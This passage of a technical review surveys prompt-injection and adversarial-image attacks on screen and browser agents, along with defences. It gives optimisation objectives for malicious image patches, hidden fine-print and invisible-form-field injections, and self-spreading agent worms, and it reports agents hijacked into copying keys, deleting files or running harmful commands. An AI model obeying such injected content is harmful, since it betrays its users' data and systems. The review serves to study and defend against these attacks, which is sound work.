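| Computer-use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 47.8 / 31.7 | 59.4 / 36.7 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 38.5 / 37.2 |
| Browser-use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 96.5 | 23.3 / 16.7 | 41.7 / 36.7 |
| Browser-use, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 84.2 | 86.7 / 73.3 | 56.7 / 46.7 |
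| Browser-use, GPT-5 | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 100 / 96.5 | 80.0 / 76.7 | 56.7 / 50.0 |

On the Amazon pages, Sonnet 3.5 completed the malicious task in 8 of 180 trials (4.44 percent), and the newer Sonnet 3.7 did so in 57 of 180 (31.67 percent). Based on the logs, the older model appears to have been better at recognising the attack. On Booking, Sonnet 3.5 recognised it and declined in 64.4 percent of trials, compared with 16.7 percent for Sonnet 3.7.

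On the three sites with pop-ups, the browser-use agents attempted the attack almost every time. Cao and colleagues credit the gap to the training and the extra defence layer in Anthropic's computer-use agent. Their experiment cannot isolate that cause. The computer-use agents faced 219 test cases and the browser-use agents a different 87. The page's code also contained the injected instruction, so the browser-use agents could receive as text what the computer-use agents saw only as pixels. And on Messenger the gap runs the other way: Sonnet 3.7 completed 46.2 percent of the attacks as a computer-use agent and 16.7 percent as a browser-use agent. (Those figures rest on 13 and 10 test cases, each run three times.)

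Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attack in 29 of 30 trials when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in only 5 of 30 when the user asked for a summary. An instruction to send something looks like part of the task when the user has asked for emails to be sent.

This limits what least privilege can do. An agent that only summarises doesn't need permission to send email, and withholding that permission would block any leak by email. But an agent that replies needs the same permission the attacker wants to use, so a policy would have to limit who can receive its messages, as Conseca's did.

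Adding a warning about prompt injection to the agent's system prompt lowered the rates for some combinations of model and site and raised them for others. The effect of timing also varied by model. Sonnet 3.7 was more vulnerable when the malicious message came early in the task, and Sonnet 3.5 when it came late.

### Fine print and hidden text

A person can easily see the instructions in VPI-Bench, and Cao and colleagues name concealment as a subject for further research. How an attacker can hide text depends on how the agent reads the page. If the page's code contains text that the browser never draws, an agent that reads the code will still receive it, but an agent that works only from screenshots will not.

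The attacker's instructions have to appear on the screen for a screen agent to read them, perhaps in small type or in a colour close to the background. They also have to stay legible after the program shrinks the screenshot, which limits how small the attacker can make them, since models misread small type too. But they don't have to be invisible to people, who skip fine print even when they could read it. An agent that processes the whole screenshot may still read that text.

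Hiding the instructions also suits an attacker with no particular victim in mind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email containing hidden instructions for an agent to forward internal messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and wait for agents to summarise it.

### Rates for 2026 products

System cards, the reports that developers publish about the testing of new models, now include some injection rates. These rates mean little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

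$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported that the success rate of attacks on the model while it controlled a graphical interface was 17.8 percent after one attempt and 78.6 percent after 200. If attempts were independent, the rate would have reached 79 percent by the eighth. It probably rose more slowly because attacks succeed within a few attempts in some scenarios and almost always fail in others.

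| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with safeguards | Screen control | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan, screen control | 15 | 4.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan, all scenarios | 1 | 0.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan, all scenarios | 15 | 1.0% |
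| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, all scenarios | 15 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan, all scenarios | 15 | 9.2% |

The Fable 5.1 figures date from 1 September 2026. They come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The benchmark has 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and screen control. The attacker wants the agent to do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money. People wrote the attacks in public competitions, and Gray Swan kept 1,804 that worked on many models.

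Anthropic reports that most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred in screen control. The success rate there was 4.1 percent after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3 percent in coding and zero in tool use. The Claude models ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, and most of the rest fell between 24 and 53 percent.

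The table's figures of 78.6 percent and 4.1 percent, seven months apart, are not directly comparable because the two tests used different attacks and numbers of attempts. Rates can also differ between versions of the same benchmark. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder gave its rate as 2.0 percent after 15 attempts. The September card gives 4.8 percent for the same model, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

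Gray Swan's attacks are also fixed, and Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and still fail against new ones. For coding, Anthropic therefore also used an automated attacker that had trained on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models. With 200 attempts per scenario, this attacker succeeded in 9.26 percent of its attempts on Fable 5.1, but it succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. With Anthropic's detectors switched on, it succeeded in 2.05 percent of attempts and at least once in 18 scenarios.

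The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software failed in all 129 test scenarios. The product's safeguards probably contributed to this result. Anthropic wrote in September that browser attacks developed against the older Opus 4.7 still succeed on more recent models when the additional safeguards are off. Anthropic has since released a newer model, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

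There is less evidence from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6, which GPT-6 models have since followed. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the model rarely failed against direct attacks through chat, but attacks through tools and external content succeeded more often. A screenshot of a stranger's web page counts as external content.

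Google says it trained Gemini 3.5 Flash to resist prompt injection when it controls a screen. The Next Web noted in *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* that the company had published no research or red-team results to support this. According to 9to5Google, Google also uses a separate model in Chrome that checks each action after the agent plans it and can reject it.

### Why the same instruction can be weaker as a picture

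Although screen agents often obey readable instructions, *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, September 2026) found that models were between 2 and 300 times less likely to follow an instruction shown as an image than one supplied as text.

Researchers gave six vision-language models pairs of harmless but conflicting instructions, such as to reply in French and to reply in German, with one instruction as text and the other as a picture of text. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the text about twice as often as the picture, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often. When given only one instruction, the models followed it nearly every time in either form, so they can read and obey pictures but favour text when the two conflict.

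Zhang and colleagues used this preference to build a defence called Pictionary. The program running the agent converts every document and tool result that arrives as text into an image of black letters on a white page. The user's request and the developer's instructions stay as text. The model can still read the attacker's words, but it is less likely to obey them when they are in an image.

The threat model covers text attacks by someone who controls one document or one tool result, has no access to the model's weights, and can query the agent without limit. The evaluation uses two benchmarks that define success differently. In DirectInject, the attacker succeeds if the model calls a chosen tool, whatever the arguments. In AgentDojo, the attacker succeeds only if the agent achieves the attacker's exact goal, such as a transfer to the right account. A test case counts as broken if any of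 seven fixed attacks works.

Drawing the text as an image cut GPT-5.4 mini's rate from 75 percent to zero on DirectInject and from 29.2 to 7.7 percent on AgentDojo. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate on AgentDojo fell from 83.1 to 41.5 percent, which is still high.

Seven human experts then spent 144 hours attacking the defence, alongside two automated attackers that optimised against images directly. The researchers pooled the attacks and tried them all on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The attack success rate fell from 97.6 percent with text to 9.5 percent with images for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 83.3 to 31 percent for GPT-5.4 mini. It barely changed for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, from 100 to 97.8 percent. The two most robust models also gained little, with the rate falling from 14.3 to 11.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 19 to 16.7 percent for GPT-5.5, a difference of about one test case each.

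The defence lowered task success in customer service by at most 2.1 percentage points. On a test of fixing real software bugs, success fell by 10 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 9 for Claude Haiku 4.5, since one misread character can spoil an edit to code. Turning the untrusted text into speech also reduced attack success, from 27.3 to 1.3 percent on one audio-language model and from 50.5 to 15.8 percent on another.

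This does not contradict VPI-Bench, because the factor of 2 to 300 comes from instructions that cannot both be followed, while most of the instructions in VPI-Bench are compatible with the user's request. An agent can buy the glasses and also upload the file, so the model does not have to choose between the text and the picture.

The success rates near 100 percent in VPI-Bench came from browser-use agents, which could read the injected instruction as text. Sonnet 3.7 completed every Amazon attack as a browser-use agent, but 31.7 percent when working from screenshots. The drop could be because instructions in images influence the model less than instructions in text, but Anthropic's defences could also explain it.

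The preference for text does little to protect screen agents. Zhang and colleagues say that Pictionary gives no protection when the untrusted content is already an image, as a screenshot is. The preference may also fade, since they traced it to instruction training, which uses mostly text. In Qwen3.5-9B, that training raised the success rate of text attacks from 2.4 to 69 percent, but that of image attacks only from zero to 4.8 percent. When they trained three open models to follow harmless instructions in pictures, the success rate of image attacks rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. They expect training for screen control to have a similar effect, so the training that makes agents better at using screens would also make them easier to hijack through those screens.

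### Training a model to answer as if the instruction were blank

If the untrusted content has to stay an image, developers can try to change the model. *Erase the Injected Region* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) does this for images, audio and video with a method called ERASE.

It uses two copies of one model. The student sees the attacked input $x$, such as a photograph with an instruction pasted along one side. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, sees $\bar{x}$, the same photograph with a white patch over the instruction. For audio the patch is silence, and for video it is black frames. The student writes an answer $y$, and training pulls its prediction for each token toward the teacher's:

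$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid \bar{x}, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ is the student, and KL measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. The loss is zero when the student's predictions on the attacked input exactly match the teacher's on the blanked one. Developers need to know the instruction's location during training, but not when the model is in use.

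The test attacks tell the model to output a random string, and they count as successful if it does. On two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-Omni, ERASE reduced the measured success rate to zero for all three media. On the smaller model, an earlier defence called ARGUS blocked nearly all the audio attacks, but the model then answered only 33.1 percent of the users' questions correctly. With ERASE it answered 60.1 percent correctly, close to the 60.6 percent the undefended model achieved on clean recordings.

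The zero attack success rates are less impressive for images than for video, because even without any defence the image attacks succeeded only 4.6 percent of the time on the smaller model and 8.3 percent on the larger. SecOPD, a competing training method, also scored zero throughout.

Hong and colleagues fixed the attacks in advance, and they acknowledge that ERASE's robustness to an attacker who adapts to the defence is unknown. The models also answered questions about media rather than operating a computer.

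The method also assumes that the instruction occupies a separate region that developers can blank out without losing anything useful. This assumption can fail on screens, where the malicious instruction may be part of an email that the user wants answered.

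## Image patches that make a desktop agent run commands

An attacker can also hide a command in the pixels of an ordinary-looking picture, such as a wallpaper or a photograph. The picture may cause the agent's model to output the attacker's command as its next action.

An early version of this attack worked through captions. Some web agents run a small open model that describes each picture in words, then pass the descriptions to a larger model that chooses the actions. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, attacked the small model. Their attacker is an ordinary user of a website, such as a seller, who has the captioning model's weights but not the larger model's. The attacker can change only one image, by at most 16 steps out of 256, and looks for the change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that makes a chosen text $z$ most likely as the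 caption:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \log p_{\text{caption}}(z \mid x+\delta)$$

The false caption may misstate a product's price or colour, or lead the agent to add the product to the cart. An attack succeeds if the agent does or reports what the attacker intended, and the researchers wrote a separate check for each of 200 tasks. With GPT-4o as the larger model, 92 percent of the captions contained the attacker's text, but only 31 percent of the attacks succeeded. With GPT-4V, 67 percent succeeded.

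When the agent used no captions, the researchers attacked GPT-4o with images made using open encoders, and the success rate fell to 10 percent. In this test, the attacker no longer had the weights of any part of the agent, and at the same time the agent no longer received the attacker's message as text.

Wu and colleagues also added a second model that reviewed the agent's work and could send it back for another attempt. Attack success fell from 31 to 25 percent when this reviewer received accurate captions, but rose to 36 percent when it received the false captions too. In the latter case, the reviewer sometimes rejected correct work and recommended what the attacker wanted.

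### The objective behind a malicious image patch

Aichberger and colleagues attacked the model that chooses the agent's actions. They assume the attacker has that model's weights and can put one image on the victim's screen, either as part of a desktop wallpaper or in a social media post. The victim then asks the agent for something harmless. The attack succeeds if the model's reply exactly matches a malicious program the attacker chose in advance.

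Aichberger and colleagues call the altered picture a malicious image patch. The patch encodes the whole program, so the agent does not have to work out how to do the harm. In their experience, attacks that only steered an agent toward a goal often failed because the compromised agent could not write a working program.

In slightly simplified notation, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\mathcal{R},\;\delta} \; L\Big(f_\theta\big(p,\; q(\ell(s,b)+\delta)\big),\; y\Big)$$

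subject to

$$\delta = 0 \text{ outside } \mathcal{R}, \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad \ell(s,b)+\delta \in \{0,\dots,255\}^{H\times W\times 3},$$

$$g(s+\delta)=g(s), \quad b = 0 \text{ inside } \mathcal{R}$$

Here $s$ is the screenshot, $g$ is the screen parser and $b$ is the set of numbered boxes it draws. The function $\ell$ lays the boxes over the screenshot, and $q$ shrinks the result to the size the model accepts. The model $f_\theta$ receives this image and $p$, which is all the text in its input. $L$ is the cross-entropy loss for the malicious program $y$.

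The attacker controls only the region $\mathcal{R}$, so the change $\delta$ must be zero everywhere else. The patch measured 1,000 by 1,000 pixels on the desktop (about 14 percent of the screen) and 900 by 900 in the post (about 12 percent). The attacker could change pixel values inside the patch by up to 25 steps out of 255, more than the 16 steps common in the transfer studies. On the wallpaper, the researchers faded the changes toward the edges of the patch to make them harder to notice.

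An image file stores pixel values as whole numbers, so if the best value for an attack is 103.4, the attacker has to use 103 or 104. Rounding only at the end would introduce thousands of small errors, which together could undo the attack. Aichberger and colleagues rounded after every step of the optimisation, so they always tested an image that a computer could save and display.

The parser is harder to handle because it has no usable gradient. It either finds a button or it doesn't, and a tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference. The researchers therefore ran it once on the original screenshot and optimised the patch with the boxes already drawn. This works only if the parser draws the same boxes on the altered screenshot, so that $g(s+\delta)=g(s)$. The patch also cannot overlap any box, because the attacker cannot change pixels that the agent's software paints over. During the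 search, the researchers regularly checked whether the parser had begun to draw boxes on the patch and planned to return to an earlier version if it had, but this never happened.

The last step is resizing the screenshot, which measured 3,239 by 2,159 pixels in these tests. Shrinking it blends neighbouring pixels and can blur a fine pattern, so the attacker has to find one that still works after blending. Since the agent's resizing function may not have a gradient, the researchers substituted a similar one that does.

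### Tests in Windows Agent Arena

Aichberger and colleagues ran their tests in Windows Agent Arena, Microsoft's environment for evaluating agents that operate a Windows computer. Most of the tests used the 11-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model. The attacks aimed to make the agent run one of two harmful programs. One exhausts the computer's resources, and the other opens a pornographic website, which could get an employee fired.

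The researchers first made each patch for a single user request and a single screen. They then made "universal" patches, each for 12 requests and 12 screens, and tested them on 12 other requests and 12 other screens. Each cell in the table gives the success rate at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, followed by the rate at temperature 1, where it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

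| Test | Desktop, resources | Desktop, website | Post, resources | Post, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-screen patch, same request and screen | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| One-screen patch, new requests | 91% / 66% | 78% / 33% | 57% / 31% | 100% / 46% |
| One-screen patch, new screens | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Universal patch, new requests and screens | 100% / 89% | 100% / 90% | 100% / 75% | 100% / 84% |
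| Universal patch, also a new parser | 59% / 36% | 40% / 24% | 62% / 29% | 98% / 71% |

A patch made for one screen did not work on any other, even if the user made the same request. Training on a dozen screens produced universal patches that worked on other screens too. The one-screen patches took up to 600 search steps on the desktop and 3,000 in the post, while the universal ones took up to 20,000 and 28,000.

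Random sampling makes the attack less reliable because one wrong token counts as a failure. The search stopped when the model gave every token of the program a probability above 99 percent. If each of the website program's 52 tokens had a probability of exactly 99 percent, the whole program would appear in $0.99^{52}$, or 59 percent, of samples.

The unseen screens had limited variety, because the patch stayed in the same place on all of them. Desktop icons moved around but never covered it. The other posts in the social media feed changed, but the attacker's post always came first.

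Switching parsers changed both the boxes on the screen and the long list of elements in the text. The universal patches still worked, though much less often in three of the four settings.

In another test, the user asked the agent to summarise the latest posts on the social media site, starting from an empty desktop. The agent needed between one and ten steps to reach the site, and by then its input contained notes on what it had done. The researchers then inserted the patch into prepared screenshots of the site. On new screenshots, the resource attack succeeded 67 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 45 percent at temperature 1. The website attack succeeded 42 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 38 percent at temperature 1. At temperature 1, the agent failed to reach the site in four of five runs.

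Aichberger and colleagues optimized one desktop patch for three Llama 3.2 models together, which took about 74,000 steps. It succeeded on all three more than 90 percent of the time, even at temperature 1. Its success rate was zero on a fourth model that it had not been optimized for, the 90-billion-parameter version without instruction tuning, although it had worked on the instruction-tuned version of the same model. This fits the earlier evidence that an image which must produce an exact string rarely transfers to other models.

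All these rates are based on the model's text output. Aichberger and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the model's reply exactly matched the target program, reasoning that the agent's software would then run it.

### AgentHijack: from text to a changed computer

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested that reasoning in *AgentHijack*. They put patches on web pages, let agents visit the pages during a harmless task, and then checked what had happened to the computer.

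Their attacker has the weights of the agent's model and controls one image region on a page that the agent visits. The attacker can't change the user's request, the agent's software or anything on the computer directly. The goal is to make the agent open a terminal, the window for typed system commands, and run a chosen command. Since neither the agent's software nor the operating system has a gradient, the attacker optimises the model's output as a stand-in:

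$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{i}\left[L\big(m(i \oplus_{\Omega} \delta),\, s^*\big)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The model $m$ receives a screenshot $i$ with the patch $\delta$ in a fixed region $\Omega$, and the loss falls as the model becomes more likely to output the target text $s^*$. The patch measured 700 by 500 pixels, and each pixel value could change by at most about 32 steps out of 255.

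The researchers defined 15 harms in three groups: copying private files, such as login keys, into a folder for the attacker; altering settings or scripts; and deleting files or stopping services. A copied key counted as a success once it was in the folder, so these cases do not show that any data left the computer.

Each of the 15 harms appeared on two kinds of page, one like a GitHub project page and one like an article on the Chinese developer site CSDN. The researchers combined each version with four harmless user tasks, which gives 120 cases per model and 600 across the five models.

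Liu and colleagues scored each case in three ways:

- Target text produced: the model's output contains the attacker's full target text.
- Action accepted: the agent's software parses the output as the intended action, such as opening a terminal and entering the command.
- Computer state changed: a check at the end finds the intended harm, for example that a file is gone.

The results cover 600 cases, 120 for each of five models. The model produced the target text in 507 cases (84.5 percent), the software accepted the action in 282 (47.0 percent), and the state of the computer changed in 122 (20.3 percent).

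However, the three measures may not come from the same runs. *AgentHijack* at one point describes the text measure as an offline result, obtained before the patch goes onto a live page, and its discussion of failures mentions attacks that hit the target offline but went wrong online. But its appendix defines all three measures over online runs. If the text figure comes from offline runs, the drop from 84.5 to 47.0 percent includes attacks that failed because the live page displayed the patch slightly differently, and the parser caused only part of the drop.

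### Where the attacks were lost

Results differed greatly between models:

| Model | Target text produced | Action accepted | Computer state changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0% |
| All five | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 complete successes. On the other four models combined, the attacker changed the computer in 55 of 480 cases (11.5 percent).

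UI-TARS is the clearest example of why an agent's text output alone doesn't show whether an attack worked. It produced the attacker's text every time, but the computer's state never changed because the agent clicked in the wrong places or repeated the same actions. Nothing in these results suggests that the agent recognised the attack.

The attack failed in different ways on the other models. Aguvis often wrote explanations or fragments of commands that its software could not parse. EvoCUA tended to keep inspecting the page without acting. The two Qwen models sometimes returned to the user's task before finishing the attack. Even an accepted command could fail, for example because the wrong window was active when the agent typed it.

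Some successful attacks would have been hard for the user to notice. In one run, the agent opened a terminal, copied the target file into the attacker's folder, and went back to the user's task.

Liu and colleagues tested random patches and harmless pieces of ordinary web screenshots as controls. Neither reliably produced the target text, so the effect depends on the optimised pattern. As a third control, they moved a working patch around the page. It produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials in its original position, but in none of the 12 trials at each of eight nearby positions.

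### What the attacker needs

The position control points to a serious practical limit. An attacker may choose where an image sits on a web page, but not the victim's window size, zoom level or scroll position, any of which can move the patch on the screenshot.

Attackers can train for movement, though. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, first confirmed the weakness: when both the position of an image and its surroundings varied, earlier attack methods, including Aichberger and colleagues', had success rates near zero. Their own method, Chameleon, uses a language model to generate many versions of a web page, with the image in different places and among different content. It also adds a term to the loss that draws the model's attention to the image:

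$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda L_{\text{attn}}$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss for the attacker's chosen action, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the attention term. On six simulated websites and four open models, Chameleon did much better than the earlier methods. This shows that the need for a fixed position is a limit of particular training methods, which attackers may overcome. However, the attacker's chosen actions were ones such as clicking a promotional link, so the experiment does not show that a movable patch can make an agent run a long command.

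The need for the model's weights is harder to avoid. Neither Aichberger and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues hijacked a closed commercial model. Liu and colleagues also made a separate patch for each model they attacked. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy transferred images to closed models, but the images changed only the models' descriptions, not their commands.

Secret fine-tuning may offer less protection than secret weights. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, found that images made on an open model also worked on fine-tuned versions of it. Their attack influences which product an agent selects. Like Han and colleagues' attack on the choice between page elements, it does not require the agent to write a program. A company that builds its agent on a public model could still be exposed to attacks that influence such choices. Aichberger and colleagues'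 attack failed on a closely related model, which suggests that attacks requiring exact commands transfer less easily.

The models in *AgentHijack* are also small, with between 4 and 9 billion parameters. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model was much harder to hijack than the 4-billion-parameter one, but a single pair of models isn't enough to show that larger models are generally harder to hijack. Aichberger and colleagues' patch worked at least as well on a 90-billion-parameter model as on the 11-billion-parameter ones.

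Finally, the agents had broad permissions. The Windows agent could run any Python program it wrote, and its standing instructions stated that the user had agreed to this. In *AgentHijack*, all four user tasks required a terminal, so the agent was already going to open the tool the attacker needed. For tasks that don't need a terminal, blocking access to one would stop all 15 harms as the researchers carried them out. The operating system would have to enforce the block, because an agent with a mouse and keyboard can open a terminal the way a person does.

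For tasks that do need a terminal, Liu and colleagues suggest extra checks on file copying, changes to settings and control of services. Aichberger and colleagues propose a separate verifier that sees the user's request and the agent's next action but not the screen, so a patch cannot influence it directly. Neither group tested its proposal.

### Do rare successes add up?

Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that a patch must reach an agent built on the right model, which may keep the success rate low, but argue that a low rate could be enough. If agents become as common as chatbots, with hundreds of millions of users, an attack that works once in a million times would compromise hundreds of computers.

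The multiplication is correct, since one in a million of 300 million users is 300. But the rate is an assumption, and it combines several separate probabilities:

$$\text{victims} = N \times P(\text{right model}) \times P(\text{patch seen in place}) \times P(\text{command takes effect})$$

The experiments measured only the last of these. Suppose a million people run agents on a model the attacker has prepared for, and one in a thousand of those agents sees the patch in the right position. At *AgentHijack*'s average rate of 20.3 percent, those 1,000 exposures would change about 200 computers. The argument works without hundreds of millions of users, as long as a single open model is popular enough.

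Existing open platforms are smaller. OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, had more than 40,000 active instances in April 2026, according to *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Even if all of them used the same vulnerable model and read screens, the same assumptions would give 40 exposures and about 8 victims. An attacker could raise that number by placing many patches where agents often go.

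Aichberger and colleagues recorded no successful attacks on agents running other models, but this does not show that users of those agents are safe. They sampled about 9,200 outputs for each patch on each model. Even if those outputs were independent, zero successes would rule out only success rates above about 1 in 3,000, so a rate of one in a million remains possible.

There is still reason to doubt that the rate is so high. The resource attack needs 33 exact tokens. To produce them all once in a million samples, the model would have to give each token a probability of about 66 percent on average, because $0.66^{33}$ is roughly one in a million. Later tokens in a command are often easy to predict, so most of the difficulty is in getting the model to start the command. Aichberger and colleagues saw the program become slightly more likely on the unfamiliar model, which is well short of showing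 that the model would start writing it.

The scale argument is therefore a good reason for concern about popular open models, but for now it is only a conjecture about closed ones. Copies of a patch can also fail together, because a social media site that recompresses every uploaded picture may weaken all of them at once.

### Images that spread themselves

A patch could reach more victims if hijacked agents passed it on. Aichberger and colleagues describe how an agent might see a patch on social media and repost it, exposing other agents that see the new post. They call this possibility "the first demonstration of an *OS agent computer worm*", but neither of the two programs they tested involved reposting, and no agent reposted a patch in their experiments. They leave the spreading to future work.

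Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did simulate a self-spreading image in *Agent Smith*, but their agents chat in random pairs instead of reading screens. Each agent keeps an album of recent images. In every round, one agent in each pair picks an image from its album and sends it with a question to its partner, which answers and saves the image.

The attacker knows the models and plants an altered image in one agent's album. The attacker alters the image to minimize the sum of three losses. One makes the questioner's search software pick the image regardless of what the questioner plans to talk about, and the other two make the questioner and its partner produce a chosen harmful text. An agent counts as infected when it writes that text exactly.

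Let $c$ be the share of agents carrying the image, $\beta$ the chance that a carrier passes it to a partner who lacks it, and $\gamma$ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round, for example because newer images push it out of the album. Then

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c$$

The first term has a factor of one half because only questioners pass images on. When few agents carry the image, their share grows if $\beta > 2\gamma$ and shrinks if $\beta < 2\gamma$. In the attacker's best case, with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

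With 256 agents, varied conversations and a budget of 16 steps out of 255, 88 percent of the agents had written the harmful text at least once by round 16, and more than 99 percent by round 24. Gu and colleagues also simulated a million agents and infected almost all of them before round 32. They used one image, as their subtitle, *A Single Image Can Jailbreak One Million Multimodal LLM Agents Exponentially Fast*, indicates, but they started the million-agent run with that image in 1,024 albums to reduce computation.

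This simulation removes most of the obstacles that a screen patch faces. The agents pass on the image file, so it reaches the next model with no surrounding page and no change of position. The agents also share the same models, and when the researchers mixed agents built on two models, they made the image for both. An image on social media would have to still work when displayed on a screen, and the hijacked agent would have to complete several actions to repost it.

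For a patch to keep spreading, each hijacked agent must hijack at least one more on average. If reposting succeeded as often as *AgentHijack*'s attacks changed the computer, each repost would have to reach roughly five agents that run the right model and see the patch in the right place.

One defence for the simulated chats, *Cowpox* (2025), introduces a "cure" image that agents prefer to the harmful one, so the cure spreads in its place. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, object that agents keep talking about the cure image, which makes their conversations alike. Their method has each agent simulate future chats in several roles. If the agent keeps choosing the same image and giving similar answers, it searches its album for the harmful image and deletes it. This reduced the highest share of agents ever infected from over 95 percent to below 5.47 percent.

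Self-spreading attacks on real agent software have so far used text. Zhang, Wei and colleagues tested one on OpenClaw in an isolated network. Their attacker can publish add-ons for agents and post messages that agents read, but has no access to the models' weights. The attack is meant to make an agent save malicious instructions in its own settings, run them whenever it restarts, and pass them on to other agents. It succeeded in 63 percent of 2,250 trials across five models and spread through chains of up to five agents. It weakened along these chains mainly because models reworded the instructions as they passed them on, which would not happen to an image file.

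OpenClaw's built-in sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations the researchers examined had the necessary controls switched on.

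## Product images that change what a web agent clicks

An agent that opens a terminal in the middle of a shopping task leaves evidence of an attack. A dishonest seller may prefer something less conspicuous, such as altering a product photo so that an agent asked to buy a guitar chooses the one pictured. The agent would still buy from the right shop, at a plausible price, for delivery to the right address, so the record of its actions would look the same as after an honest sale.

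Han and colleagues built attacks of this kind in 2026, as did Seip and Hein. In each, the attacker uses the weights of the agent's model to prepare one image, uploads it as any seller could, and controls nothing else on the page.

### Earlier attacks on web agents

Earlier attackers mostly wanted the agent to do something outside its task. *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) studies the theft of personal data. The attacker controls the page's code, for example as a dishonest web developer or the supplier of a software library the site uses, and writes the attack by hand, without optimizing a loss function. The attack adds an invisible form field labelled as the right place for the user's name or email address. A script sends the attacker whatever the agent types there, then deletes the field.

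The attack succeeds if the agent types the data into the false field. On 177 steps from realistic web tasks, an agent using GPT-4V did so up to 70 percent of the time, depending on where the field was. It then usually continued its task. When the attacker wanted the user's whole request, the invisible field never worked, because the part of the agent that determined what to type received only the screenshot. Faintly visible text succeeded up to 16 percent of the time.

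Zhang and colleagues' Chameleon attack, which trains on many versions of a web page, is meant to make the agent open a web address chosen by the attacker. It counts as successful only if the agent's output matches the target command exactly. When pixel values could change by up to 32 steps out of 255, the average success rate ranged from 16.6 percent on Qwen2-VL-7B to 50.1 percent on LLaVA-1.5-13B. Images made on one model sometimes worked on others from the same family, with success rates of 14 and 19 percent in two tests. The success rate was zero between LLaVA and the other models, in both directions.

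### Why the attacker cannot aim at a fixed label

A web agent's model picks a product by its label, which can change each time the page loads. A guitar might be element 21 when the shop lists it first and element 34 after the shop inserts advertisements above it. An image optimised to produce "click 21" would then make the agent click another seller's product.

In their WebMirage attack, Han and colleagues deal with this by changing the target answer along with the page. They first identify positions on a page that serve the same purpose and have similar sizes, such as the tiles in a grid of search results. To make a training page, they place the attacker's image in one of these positions and fill the rest with harmless images of the same type. They then rebuild the list of elements and write a target answer that uses the label the attacker's product has on that page.

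The attacker looks for one perturbation $\delta$ that works on average across these pages:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{k,\mathbf{z}}\left[L_{\text{action}}\big(I(x+\delta,\,k,\,\mathbf{z}),\; q_k,\; y_k\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the product photo, $k$ is its position, and $\mathbf{z}$ is the set of neighbouring images. $I$ is the resulting screenshot, $q_k$ is the text input with the rebuilt list, and $y_k$ is the answer that selects the attacker's product on that page. In effect, the image has to make the model choose the product, and the model then supplies the label. Encoding a number in the image would not be enough, because the correct label keeps changing.

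### Optimising only the words that reach the browser

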